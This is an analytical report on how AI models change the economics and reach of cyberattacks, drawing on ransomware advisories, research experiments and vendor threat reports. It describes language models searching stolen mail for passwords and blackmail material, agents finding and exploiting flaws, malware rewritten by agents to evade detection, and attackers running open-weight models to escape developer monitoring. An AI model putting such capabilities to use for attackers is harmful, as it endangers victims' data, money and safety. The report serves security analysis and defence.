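# AI-Assisted Cyberattacks: New Targets, State-Linked Attackers and Intolerable Risk

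## Attackers, targets and the costs of an intrusion

An AI-assisted cyberattack is an attack on a computer system in which the attacker uses an AI model to do part of the work. Most of these models are large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and computer code, and can operate other software when connected to it. Attackers use them to draft deceptive emails, write malicious software, search for flaws in programs and, increasingly, carry out parts of a break-in. Specialists disagree about who is at risk from these attacks and how great the risk is.

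Much of the disagreement is about the resources an intrusion takes: labour, skill, time and money. These have largely determined who attacks whom, which is why a foreign intelligence service may study a defence ministry for months while nobody studies a particular schoolteacher's laptop. If AI reduces the resources needed, that pattern may change, but how it changes depends on which parts of an intrusion use those resources.

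### From a software flaw to a ransom

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment, often with a threat to publish stolen files. One such program, Medusa, has circulated since 2021. By April 2026 its operators had hit more than 500 victims in fields such as medicine, education, law and manufacturing, according to CISA, FBI and HHS's *#StopRansomware* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency, the FBI and the health department last updated this advisory in August 2026. The operators use mostly common methods, so a Medusa attack is a fair example of an ordinary intrusion.

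Medusa's operators usually start with a known flaw in some program and look for organisations that have not yet installed the fix, so choosing a target takes them little effort. To use the flaw they need an exploit, which is code or a procedure that turns a software flaw into access or damage. They have used newly announced exploits within 24 hours, and have sometimes had one up to a week before the public learned of the flaw. Finding a zero-day, a flaw that attackers know of before the software's maker has issued a fix, can take months of expert research, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025). The US agencies have seen no sign that Medusa's operators do this work themselves. The operators get exploits from unknown suppliers or rely on attacking before the victim's technicians install the fix.

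They can also buy access. Initial access brokers are criminals who break into networks and sell access to others. Medusa's operators offer them between $100 and $1 million, presumably depending on the victim's size and the quality of the access. The brokers rely mainly on phishing, sending messages that trick people into giving up their passwords. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) put the cost of a crude phishing email at only $25, for fifteen minutes of work at $100 an hour, with nothing added for sending it to 112 people. A personalised message takes longer because somebody has to look up each recipient first.

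Intruders usually start with control of one account or one machine, which is seldom worth much by itself. They must then work out how the network is laid out, obtain the passwords of users with more access, move from machine to machine and avoid setting off the security software. Medusa's operators do most of this with legitimate administrators' tools, many of them free. But the work takes the time of someone who knows what to do next, because no two networks have the same layout and a mistake can alert the defenders.

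The intruders then copy the files they want, shut down the backup services, encrypt what remains and leave a note giving the victim 48 hours to get in touch. If the victim doesn't respond, they telephone or send an email. They check the victim's published revenue before setting the ransom. Their website shows a countdown to the release of the stolen files, which the victim can extend by a day for $10,000. This work requires staff, who are not always reliable. After one victim paid, a second Medusa member got in touch, claimed that the negotiator had stolen the money and asked for half of it again.

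An intruder who wants secrets takes much the same steps but doesn't send a ransom note. The expense comes from staying hidden, perhaps for months, and having someone read the stolen data.

Defenders describe all these steps in a shared vocabulary called ATT&CK, which the American organisation MITRE maintains, publishes for free and bases on observations of real attacks. In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's purpose at a given point, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE currently lists 15 tactics for attacks on company networks. They run from reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) through initial access, persistence (keeping a foothold), credential access (stealing passwords) and lateral movement (going from one machine to others) to exfiltration (stealing data) and impact (damaging it). Under these, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 227 techniques and 479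 sub-techniques. Older studies use 14 tactics because MITRE split one in two in April 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026) for that month. ATT&CK records what attackers do but not how much effort or money each step takes, so a count of techniques cannot by itself show how much harder or easier an attack has become.

### Who attacks

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) borrows a Canadian government scheme that sorts attackers into states, criminals, political activists, terrorists, thrill-seekers and insiders. He warns that one organisation can fit several categories. The research organisation RAND instead ranks attackers by ability, on a scale of five "operational capacities". Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use this scale in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* to judge how much protection a secret needs against each capacity. The debate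 over AI is mostly about a few of these attacker types.

Novices have little skill and hardly any budget. Many run tools that other people have published, for thrills, amusement or curiosity, though some hope to make money. They generally leave obvious traces because they lack the skill to hide them.

Criminal groups want to be paid. The larger ones have real expertise, and Lohn notes that some include state hackers earning money on the side. Many work from countries that shield them from foreign police. They need to stay hidden only until they have locked or stolen the data, since they then have to reveal themselves to collect payment.

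Ransomware has also become a service that criminals sell to one another. Developers write the malicious software and maintain the leak website, while customers, known as affiliates, carry out the attacks. Medusa began as a closed group and had moved to this arrangement by early 2023. The developers may negotiate the ransom themselves when an affiliate is inexperienced. A newer service, Gunra, opened to affiliates in January 2026. According to FBI, CISA and partners' *#StopRansomware* (2026), it includes a control panel, a kit for assembling customised ransomware, versions for different operating systems, and written instructions. Gunra's operators also try to recruit penetration testers, professionals whom companies hire to probe their defences, as brokers in return for a share of the ransom. The operators work mostly between ten at night and six in the morning, when administrators are asleep.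 Beginners could therefore already buy much of the skill they lack, so AI will change what they can do only if it improves on what these services provide.

An advanced persistent threat, or APT, is a skilled, well-resourced group, usually tied to a state, that seeks lasting access to chosen targets. It may want to steal secrets, or to be in place to disrupt a power grid or a bank later. These groups have large teams and use networks of computers around the world to disguise where their attacks come from. If they are noticed, they can lose an operation that took months to prepare. In the SolarWinds operation, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, the intruders hid their code in a software company's routine updates and read the email of American government departments for months before anyone found them.

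These kinds of attackers respond quite differently to cost. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that profit-seekers spread their attacks over many poorly defended victims, while expense hardly matters to a state preparing a disruption. That seems right about money but less clearly so about people. Even a rich intelligence service has a limited number of experts, so anything that frees their time lets it take on more targets.

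### Who has been left alone

An attacker can put great effort into one valuable victim or send the same simple attack to millions. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that almost nobody has managed both at once, because tailoring an attack to its victim takes hours of human work. They have in mind competent criminals who want money and treat an exploit as an investment to recover from many victims. This has protected people who are not worth the effort of a tailored attack.

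A previously unaffected target is a person, organisation or product that attackers used to leave alone because attacking it cost more than it returned. A specialised program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break than one with 10 million, since fewer people have examined it for flaws. But as Carlini and colleagues point out, it has a thousandth as many possible victims, and the exploit is not a thousand times cheaper. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular programs, although their makers defend them better.

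Or take a private individual whose messages contain evidence of an affair. Ordinary ransomware encrypts her files, and she can ignore the demand if she has a backup. She might pay a great deal to keep the messages private, but a criminal would have to read through her correspondence to find them, and no gang can afford the labor to do that for each of a hundred thousand infected computers.

Neither target was ever fully safe. The individual gets bulk phishing like everybody else. A small clinic that runs a popular remote-access program and is late with an update may well be attacked by Medusa, whose operators pick victims by their unpatched software. Such people and organisations have escaped attacks designed specifically for them, but they are poorly placed to resist one. Lohn notes that smaller organisations cannot afford large teams of defenders or the most talented ones, whereas a major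 bank keeps specialists on watch around the clock.

### What AI can add

Uplift usually means the difference that access to an AI system makes to what an attacker can do, compared with a stated baseline. A chatbot gives a beginner a large advantage over a beginner with no tools, but a smaller one over a beginner who has bought Gunra's kit. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets people mount attacks that were beyond them, from throughput uplift, which lets them do what they already could, but faster or against more victims. They judged in March 2025 that the frontier models of the time, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, mainly provided throughput uplift, but models have improved greatly since then.

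AI can help an attacker by giving advice. The Google DeepMind team drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and many of the examples they list are research questions about published flaws, a target's computer systems or the people who work there. In these cases the model is used like a manual or a knowledgeable colleague, and the attacker still performs every step.

A model can also write tools. Attackers in the same records asked for additions to malicious programs and for more persuasive fraudulent emails. Writing tools seems to be the most common serious use. The AI developer Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for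 instance by writing malware, and only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement. The company chose accounts whose activity it could trace in enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for attackers in general. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* found some AI use under all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK.

The largest change comes when a model runs steps of the attack itself. An attack agent is software that lets a language model plan and carry out steps of an intrusion with little human direction. Even with AI advice and tools, a competent person still has to spend hours working inside the victim's network. If an agent can do that work reliably, one operator can attack several victims at once. Anthropic concluded that AI's ability to link several stages of an attack has weakened the older methods of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and that ATT&CK does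 not fully capture what makes such attackers dangerous. MITRE has begun to adapt ATT&CK, and the October 2026 edition includes new AI-related techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

### Three views

Carlini and colleagues argue that AI makes neglected people and products worth attacking because it cuts the labour needed per victim. Another view is that AI narrows the gap between ordinary groups and states by supplying expertise that only well-funded teams could previously assemble. A third view is that attacks will stay largely familiar and defenders will gain from the same tools, so no single answer covers the whole field, as Lohn argues.

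The two views differ partly over what has been holding attackers back. If it is the labour each victim requires, the neglected targets should suffer first. If it is expertise, weak groups should begin carrying out attacks that used to require strong ones. It could also be something a model does little to provide, such as a safe way to collect a ransom, and in that case easier break-ins would change less than either view predicts.

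They also differ on who gains most. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought that states already had the resources they needed and would gain little from the models of that time. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, reports that its members' safety rules deal mainly with unskilled attackers and generally leave out APTs, even though APTs may be able to do the most harm. It does not settle whether the greater concern is many novices each gaining a little or a single group gaining enough for one very large attack.

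A software company may use AI to find and fix a flaw within hours, but a clinic that uses the software still has to install the fix, and Medusa's operators rely on delays in installing it.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that past attacks are weak evidence about a catastrophic one, because most past attackers were criminals with good reason to avoid the best-defended shared systems. The argument is theoretical and concerns finance. If it holds more widely, counts of ransomware victims can test whether criminals are reaching new targets, but they provide almost no evidence about the likelihood of a rare and very destructive attack by a state.

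## The view that AI makes neglected targets worth attacking

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, use "depth" to mean a costly attack on one valuable victim and "breadth" to mean a generic attack on millions. Criminals have had to choose between the two because only people could tailor an attack to its victim. Language models can now do some of that work, so the group expects criminals to attack many victims and tailor each attack.

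Criminals could use AI to look for flaws in little-used programs, which were previously not worth the trouble. They could also have a model examine each infected computer and work out what its owner would pay most to protect.

### Why most people escape targeted attacks

The economics behind this argument predates language models. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research (2010) wanted to explain why so few internet users come to harm when so many neglect basic precautions. He sorted attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. He called an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people costs hardly any more, as with spam, and non-scalable if somebody has to work on each victim, so that twice as many victims cost twice as much.

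Herley took as an example a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800, and assumed that it only just covered its costs. An attacker who spent the same $2,800 on an hour of minimum-wage work per target would reach 386 people. To earn as much as the spammer, she would have to succeed far more often or take far more from each victim. A better success rate is not enough by itself. In an experiment he cites, personalised phishing fooled 72% of recipients and generic phishing 16%, but the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people.

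The targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth much more than average, and she must be able to identify them. Attacking anyone else isn't worth her time, even if their passwords are weak.

Herley also asked when a spammer would gain by personalising messages. On his figures, the extra cost had to stay below about two thousandths of a cent per message. Nobody can do useful work by hand for that amount, so mass attacks had to be fully automatic.

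Carlini and colleagues do not cite Herley, but they in effect propose that language models can make some of his non-scalable attacks scalable. A model still costs something for each victim. The cheap models they tested could read half a million emails for roughly $60 to $100, which is six to ten times Herley's limit per message. That is too expensive for spam at 2010 returns, but very cheap for someone who hopes to get $500 out of a victim.

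### How many victims an attack needs

The group sums up the attacker's position in a simple formula, which they adapted from a 2017 paper on the economics of ransomware by Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An attacker must understand how a program works before breaking into it. The attacker has to do this only once, however many users the program has, and it takes about as long for an obscure program as for a famous one of the same size.

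The lower this fixed cost, the fewer victims a criminal needs to break even. Suppose, using illustrative figures that do not come from the paper, that he makes an average of $5 from each infected computer. If the exploit costs $40,000, he needs 8,000 victims. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, he needs only 400, and programs with a few hundred or a few thousand users become worth attacking.

But he also has to negotiate with victims and launder what they pay. The paper's "profit" already accounts for these costs, but separating them shows what happens if AI makes exploits cheaper without changing the cost of handling victims.

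| Handling cost per victim | Victims needed with a $40,000 exploit | Victims needed with a $2,000 exploit |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 8,000 | 400 |
| $3 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| $4 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| $4.75 | 160,000 | 8,000 |
| $5 or more | No number is enough | No number is enough |

If handling each victim costs $4.75, the criminal needs as many victims to break even with the cheap exploit as he did with the expensive one when handling cost nothing. If handling costs $5, it uses up all the revenue from each victim, and even a free exploit would not help him. That $5 in revenue is an average over everyone he infects. If it comes from one victim in 100 paying $500, he can spend up to $500 on handling for each victim who pays, including the time he loses on people who negotiate and then refuse.

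Carlini and colleagues point out that the model doesn't have to be very reliable. If one attempted exploit in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the criminal loses about a tenth of his income. This seems right for victims who have nobody watching their systems. Against a company with a security team, a failed attempt could also expose the attacker.

### Searching stolen files

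The group tested these ideas with the models of late 2024 and early 2025. To simulate a criminal with a lot of stolen data, they used the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The collection contains about half a million messages to and from 150 employees.

They looked for passwords first, using both language models and the kind of conventional program that companies use to stop confidential data from leaking. The conventional program found slightly more than 300 passwords with a precision (the share of flagged items that were passwords) just below 70%. A language model found over 600 with a precision above 95%. The conventional search cost $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models cost roughly $60 to $100. The group calculates that the more expensive search is worth it if a password brings in more than $0.40 and checking the results costs nothing. They warn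 that people email passwords much less often now than in 2002, so the difference between the methods is more informative than the totals.

The difference was greater in some other languages. The group translated 1,000 documents, half of which contained passwords. The conventional program found 233 passwords in Japanese, roughly 100 fewer than in English, and only 21 in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. The language model's count varied by no more than 6% between languages. Until now, people may have had some protection from gangs that could not read their language.

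Material for blackmail is harder to find than a password, because the evidence may be spread over many messages that look harmless individually. The group gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's correspondence and had it describe that person's relationships. It correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a colleague. None of the other models could do this reliably. Processing the whole collection would cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, for example, a criminal would spend $20 per employee to find only one possible blackmail victim, who might refuse to pay.

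The cost depends heavily on how rare the valuable material is. In another test, the group searched a million images from a public collection of web pictures and found 12 with sensitive financial information. At about one cent per image, the search cost roughly $10,000, or more than $800 per useful picture. A private phone is a much richer source. From 540 photos that one of the researchers took in 2024, the models worked out family members' names, birth dates and addresses, and found medical details on a scanned invoice.

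These experiments measured how well models find sensitive material, not whether anyone would pay to keep it private. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype that also writes ransom notes mentioning the victim's own files. A complete attack costs about $0.70. Its developers expect such notes to make more victims pay and to make small victims profitable. This is plausible, but a prototype's running costs are not evidence of how real victims would respond.

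### Searching little-used software

For the other half of the argument, Carlini and colleagues chose 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. These small programs add features to the browser, and their code is easy to obtain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported possible flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, three of high severity and 16 of medium severity. The model could not produce working exploits to prove its findings.

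The search cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. The group nevertheless thought it unprofitable, because companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for reports of similar flaws, and a flaw that affects fewer than 1,000 people should be worth far less. For a company with a million users, $501 is a twentieth of a cent per user. At that rate, a serious flaw in one of these extensions would be worth about 50 cents. But rewards are a poor guide to what a criminal could earn. A criminal who made even $1 per user from an extension with 900 users would recover the $90 ten times over. Whether an attack would be profitable depends almost entirely on the profit per victim, which the experiment did not measure.

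The researchers reported the flaws to the extensions' developers, but only one replied. In one case the developer had let a domain name expire, and anyone who bought it could have attacked every user of the extension. Cheap attacks on obscure software are worrying partly because there may be nobody to fix the flaws.

### What newer models have changed

Language models are now good at finding new flaws in popular software, which the group wrote in 2025 they were not yet able to do well. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Engineers with no security training set it to work overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. The model can also build exploits to confirm its own findings, which the researchers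 had to do by hand in the extension experiment.

Searching little-used software has become cheaper too. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes an automated search of plugins, which are add-ons for WordPress, the software that many websites run on. The system discards more than 80% of its false findings by testing them. People still spent 30 to 60 minutes verifying each flaw, which at ordinary wages could easily cost more than the $20 search. A criminal could skip some of this checking and try the exploit.

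The $2,000 exploit in the example above is now realistic for some purposes. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview built eight Windows exploits for an average of about $2,000 each. But Microsoft had already published fixes for those flaws, and the exploits only give more control to someone who already has access to the machine. The attacker would still have to find targets, get in and avoid detection.

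Searching stolen files has probably also become cheaper. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2025 that the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. Even after a ninefold fall, a $3,000 search for blackmail material would cost about $330.

These advances also raise a difficulty for the argument. In 2025 obscure programs were attractive because models could break them but not popular ones. If a model can now break both, a criminal might prefer to attack the program with 10 million users. However, makers of popular software fix flaws quickly, and many of their products update themselves. Ptacek (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, expects attackers to stop choosing and "just aim at everything", including routers, printers and other devices that someone has to update in person. Regional banks and hospital chains have many such devices.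 He thinks the devices have been fairly safe because the best exploit developers preferred more prestigious and lucrative targets, but an AI agent can work on dull ones all night.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that as flaws become easy to find, the bottleneck for defenders will be checking reports, deciding which matter and repairing the software. A large company can hire people for this, but the author of a free browser extension probably can't.

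### Finding victims and getting paid

A criminal who can break in cheaply still has to choose victims and turn access into money. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argued that researchers had neglected both problems and that they explain why many technically possible attacks never happen.

If one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack and a criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts, he must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Herley doubted that criminals could often find such a sign. They would need many examples of profitable victims to learn what distinguishes them, and they can't get those examples until they know whom to attack.

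Language models do help with this problem. Herley was thinking of signs such as a person's address or occupation, whereas a model can read the person's messages. But it can do so only after the break-in, so the method suits criminals who already have access to many computers and want to know which are worth more effort. The model also can't reliably predict who will pay. A man may be desperate to hide an affair but have no money, or his wife may already know about it.

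Getting paid may be the harder problem. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves use "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form the bank cannot recover. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to fail. Herley concluded that the supply of mules limits theft from bank accounts, and that stolen passwords are plentiful and cheap as a result. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes the same pattern in other cybercrime research. For example, spammers could easily replace their web addresses and servers, but most of their sales went through a handful of banks.

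In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues had a model operate a bank's website from inside a customer's browser and fill in a $500 transfer, which took 11 clicks and about $3 of computing. The bank would not have been vulnerable in practice, because it asks the customer for a second confirmation before sending money to someone new. Even without that safeguard, a thief would have needed an account to receive the money and a way to empty it before the bank noticed.

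Extortion avoids part of this difficulty because victims send the money themselves. Cryptocurrency has also helped, since no bank can reverse the payment. Carlini and colleagues mention Bitcoin as an earlier technology that changed the economics of malicious software. The limit for a ransomware gang is therefore more likely to be the victim's ability and willingness to pay. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) considers ransom demands against companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million. The experts whose estimates it reports agree that once attackers are reasonably competent, payments depend mainly on the victim's finances, backups and insurance. Better selection of stolen files might raise the ransom somewhat, but the experts expect AI to have a modest effect on payment size, even with very capable models.

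That evidence concerns the size of each payment, while the neglected-targets argument is mostly about the number of victims. But the two are connected if gangs have a limited capacity to negotiate ransoms and launder money. *Ransomware 3.0* puts the average ransom payment in 2025 at more than $2 million and notes that gangs preferred going after prominent victims to going after many. A gang with three good negotiators would have little reason to use them on hundreds of small ransoms. Cheaper break-ins would give it more companies to choose from, and it might pick richer ones. Small victims become attractive to such a gang only if software can also do the negotiating and laundering at very low cost.

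*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will allow people without technical knowledge to launch attacks, and that those with no hope of a $2 million ransom may be content with small ones. It also notes that many targets sometimes become available at once, such as when someone publishes a large batch of stolen passwords. A human gang can try only some of the passwords before their owners change them, while AI agents could try them all.

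If many criminals did this, they would also reduce one another's profits. Herley observed in 2010 that mass attacks drive down the price of whatever they produce, as had happened with stolen passwords and infected computers. Blackmail could similarly become less profitable if people began receiving several threats a month and learned to ignore them. The $5 per victim in the example would then shrink, and criminals would again need more victims to break even.

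No direct evidence yet shows which of these effects is stronger. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI and software flaws, found that attackers had used AI agents in real incidents but that no source attributed a measurable share of intrusions to such agents.

### Attackers who do not want money

Carlini and colleagues limit their argument to criminals seeking profit. They mention other motives, including curiosity, espionage, sabotage and political protest, as when intruders altered the US Department of Justice's website in 1996 to read "Department of Injustice".

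Many of these attackers only need to break in. Herley gives the example of someone who wants a celebrity's password or a company's customer records and doesn't need to turn them into cash. The difficulty of collecting money may protect a poor person from extortion, but it doesn't protect her from an attacker with a grudge. If AI makes it easier to break into her accounts, he gets the full benefit. He also doesn't have to search for a suitable victim, since he already knows whom he wants to hurt.

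Like an extortionist, an intelligence service that has copied a hundred thousand mailboxes needs people to read them, often in several languages. The group assumed in 2025 that states already had the resources they needed, but the Enron experiments suggest that a model could do much of this reading. A service could then spy on minor officials, exiles or students whom it had previously ignored, and the operation would not need a ransom to be worthwhile.

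An attacker who wants to cause disruption would judge targets by the damage he could do, and the number of people who use a program is a poor guide to that. If a control program has only 50 users but they run power stations, a saboteur might be interested in it even if criminals are not.

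## The view that AI narrows the gap between ordinary groups and states

Spies and saboteurs often want something found only in hardened targets, which are systems that their owners patch, monitor and defend to good current practice. Breaking into these systems takes specialists whom few groups can employ. Some analysts think AI matters chiefly because models can now do part of the specialists' work, which lets organised groups attempt attacks that used to require a state.

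### What made the strongest groups strong

Advanced persistent threats employ people other attackers cannot find or afford. The American think tank CNAS (2025) observed that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. It saw this as one reason cyberattacks played a fairly small part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although many experts had predicted a sweeping cyber offensive.

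Many of those hours go into finding flaws and writing exploits. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attackers used to run short of working exploits and people skilled enough to use them. The company found several groups that had set its Claude models to look for flaws around the clock. One group, which included two undergraduates in China, obtained more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a single month. It also built working exploits for several families of such equipment.

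Language is another bottleneck. An email meant to fool a Ukrainian official has to read as though a Ukrainian wrote it. An intelligence service can hire linguists, while a gang has to rely on the languages its members speak. The *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), from the American security company CrowdStrike, mentions a criminal group that used AI to translate its bait into Ukrainian.

Security products recognise malicious programs they have seen before. A group that wants to stay hidden therefore needs its own tools, and programmers to rewrite them whenever a product detects one. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group using AI agents to rewrite its malware repeatedly until security products stopped flagging it. AI can also fill gaps in a team's knowledge. CrowdStrike thinks an India-linked group used it to build malicious files in formats the group knew little about.

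Running many operations at once also takes staff, because somebody has to ketrack of what the group has learned about each network. AI agents can now keep target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions from one session to the next, and a lead agent can divide the work among others.

### Catching up and scaling up

Writers on this subject often confuse the claim that AI gives ordinary groups the abilities of states with the claim that it gives states more speed and scale. Both may be true, but only the first would narrow the gap.

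Suppose a gang has two operators and a state agency has 200, and each operator can handle one intrusion at a time. If AI lets each operator handle ten, the gang goes from 2 intrusions to 20 and the agency from 200 to 2,000, so the agency still carries out a hundred times as many. But if AI lets the gang break into a particular bank that it could never have broken into before, the gang has caught up with the agency on that target, however many other banks the agency is attacking.

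States are seeking to run larger cyber operations. Hultquist (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, writes that APT31, a group linked to China, is experimenting with agents to automate reconnaissance and expand its operations. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, also lists larger state operations among the likely results of autonomous attack agents.

In May 2025 Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, predicted that states would widen their lead over other attackers. In the near term, it expected only highly capable states to have the investment, training data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt models built by others. This seemed right in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that an AI agent had largely carried out, probably for the Chinese state. Ten months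 later, Anthropic reported that the same method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anyone can now download free software that reproduces much of the method.

The evidence that ordinary groups are catching up with states is more mixed. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. According to Anthropic, the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress to enter at least four websites, and copied about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. That is a lot for one person to do, but the records came from a search function that the platform had left exposed, which suggests it was not well defended.

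Similarly, in Google's main example, a financially motivated attacker broke into one organisation's cloud systems and used agents to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* compares the scale of such attacks to that of state-backed groups. But scale is only part of what a state can do, and an attacker who steals thousands of passwords may still be unable to break into a foreign ministry.

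A case from May 2026 comes closer to showing a gain in ability. The Google analyst's post *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI's help. The criminals planned to use it in a large-scale attack, which Google may have prevented by finding the exploit first. Some criminals could already buy zero-days, but this case is new because the group apparently didn't have to buy one.

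### Who gains most

In February 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that AI would on average help smaller criminal groups more than state hackers, according to CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle*. Google had seen state groups use its Gemini model for research, routine tasks and fixing code, but none had used it to automate a large part of an attack. By September, he assumed that every attacker was using AI and had benefited from it, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

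CrowdStrike thinks it highly likely that "moderately resourced" attackers benefit most, and cites Punk Spider, the criminal group behind the Akira ransomware, as an example. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis written after April 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a possible explanation. Groups in the middle know enough to check and use what a model produces, but lacked the resources to work at the speed and scale that AI now allows. Beginners can't check the output, and the strongest states mostly refine abilities they already had.

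CSIS also puts North Korea in the middle, although CrowdStrike's sentence names only Punk Spider. If CSIS is right about North Korea, part of the closing gap is between weaker and stronger states.

Anthropic takes the strongest position, claiming that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals, and that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it is.

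These answers conflict less than they seem to. Hultquist was comparing criminals with states, while CrowdStrike was comparing moderately resourced attackers with those above and below them. Punk Spider is a criminal group, so it could be an example for either comparison. CrowdStrike elsewhere counts it among the sophisticated ransomware groups, so it is more skilled than "moderately resourced" suggests. It probably has fewer people and less money than a state.

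Taken literally, Anthropic's claim would mean that the weakest attackers have gained the most, since they started furthest behind. The company's cases don't establish that, because it chose the most notable and novel ones it had seen, and several of the people involved had relevant experience. One of the undergraduates had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another. Students like these are closer to CrowdStrike's middle group than to a novice who runs other people's tools for fun.

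### Whether states need the help

Carlini and colleagues expected states to gain little, partly because states already had the resources they needed. They also pointed out that the models of early 2025 were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, so they were of little use to a team of experts trying to steal millions of dollars from a single victim.

Mythos Preview has since removed the doubt about models' skill, but the point about resources is still partly right. In 2026 CSIS still described Russia and China as using AI to refine what they could already do. It cited malware that a Russian group equipped with a language model in 2025. CrowdStrike judged this malware no more effective than ordinary malware and thought the group was only experimenting.

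But even a well-funded service has only so much of its experts' time. CNAS notes that cyberattacks are hard to fit into a war because they must be prepared months ahead. A model that cut preparation from months to weeks would be very useful to a state, even if its hackers learned nothing new from it.

### Noise and stealth

Hultquist thinks criminals gain more, partly because groups that specialise in espionage may have no use for an agent's speed and scale if these make their operations easier to detect.

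Thieves can tolerate more noise if they finish before anyone reacts. CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to move from the first machine they control to others on the network. The average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike doesn't say how much of this is due to AI, but these short times suggest why criminals would welcome a fast agent. Hultquist expects them to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

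AI can also help intruders hide, as it did when the Russian group's agents rewrote malware until nothing flagged it. But this only helps against tools that look for malware. In 82% of CrowdStrike's detections in 2025 there was no malware, because intruders often used stolen accounts and legitimate tools. Defenders have to catch these intruders by noticing odd behaviour, which rewriting malware does not disguise.

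A better reply is that much of the work happens outside the victim's network, where the victim can't detect it. The group with the two undergraduates tested its exploits on laboratory copies of the equipment it planned to attack. Agents can also sort stolen files on the spies' own computers. A careful spy service could use AI for these jobs and have its best people move through the network themselves, although it would gain less speed.

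Attackers who use a commercial model also risk being monitored by its developer. Anthropic could expose the operations in its report because the attackers were using Claude. An open-weight model avoids this risk because anyone can download its parameters and run it where the developer cannot monitor it. ITPro mentions a China-linked group that ran a local model on cloud systems it had broken into. Open-weight models tend to be weaker, but CyberScoop cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that they catch up with the most advanced models within four to eight months.

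### Mistakes that beginners miss

Critics of the idea that AI turns novices into experts usually object that novices can't tell when a model is wrong. CrowdStrike says that less skilled attackers often make operational errors for this reason. It found the same encryption flaws in two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord. The people who released the programs had apparently missed the flaws, which CrowdStrike traced to templates from WormGPT, an AI model without safeguards.

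Anthropic's cases suggest that operators now need to understand less about the systems they attack. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, often gave an AI agent a general goal and let it examine the victim's systems, write programs and keep trying until it finished. Anthropic writes that very often the operator may not have understood the network the agent was working in. In one supply-chain theft, agents did nearly all the work.

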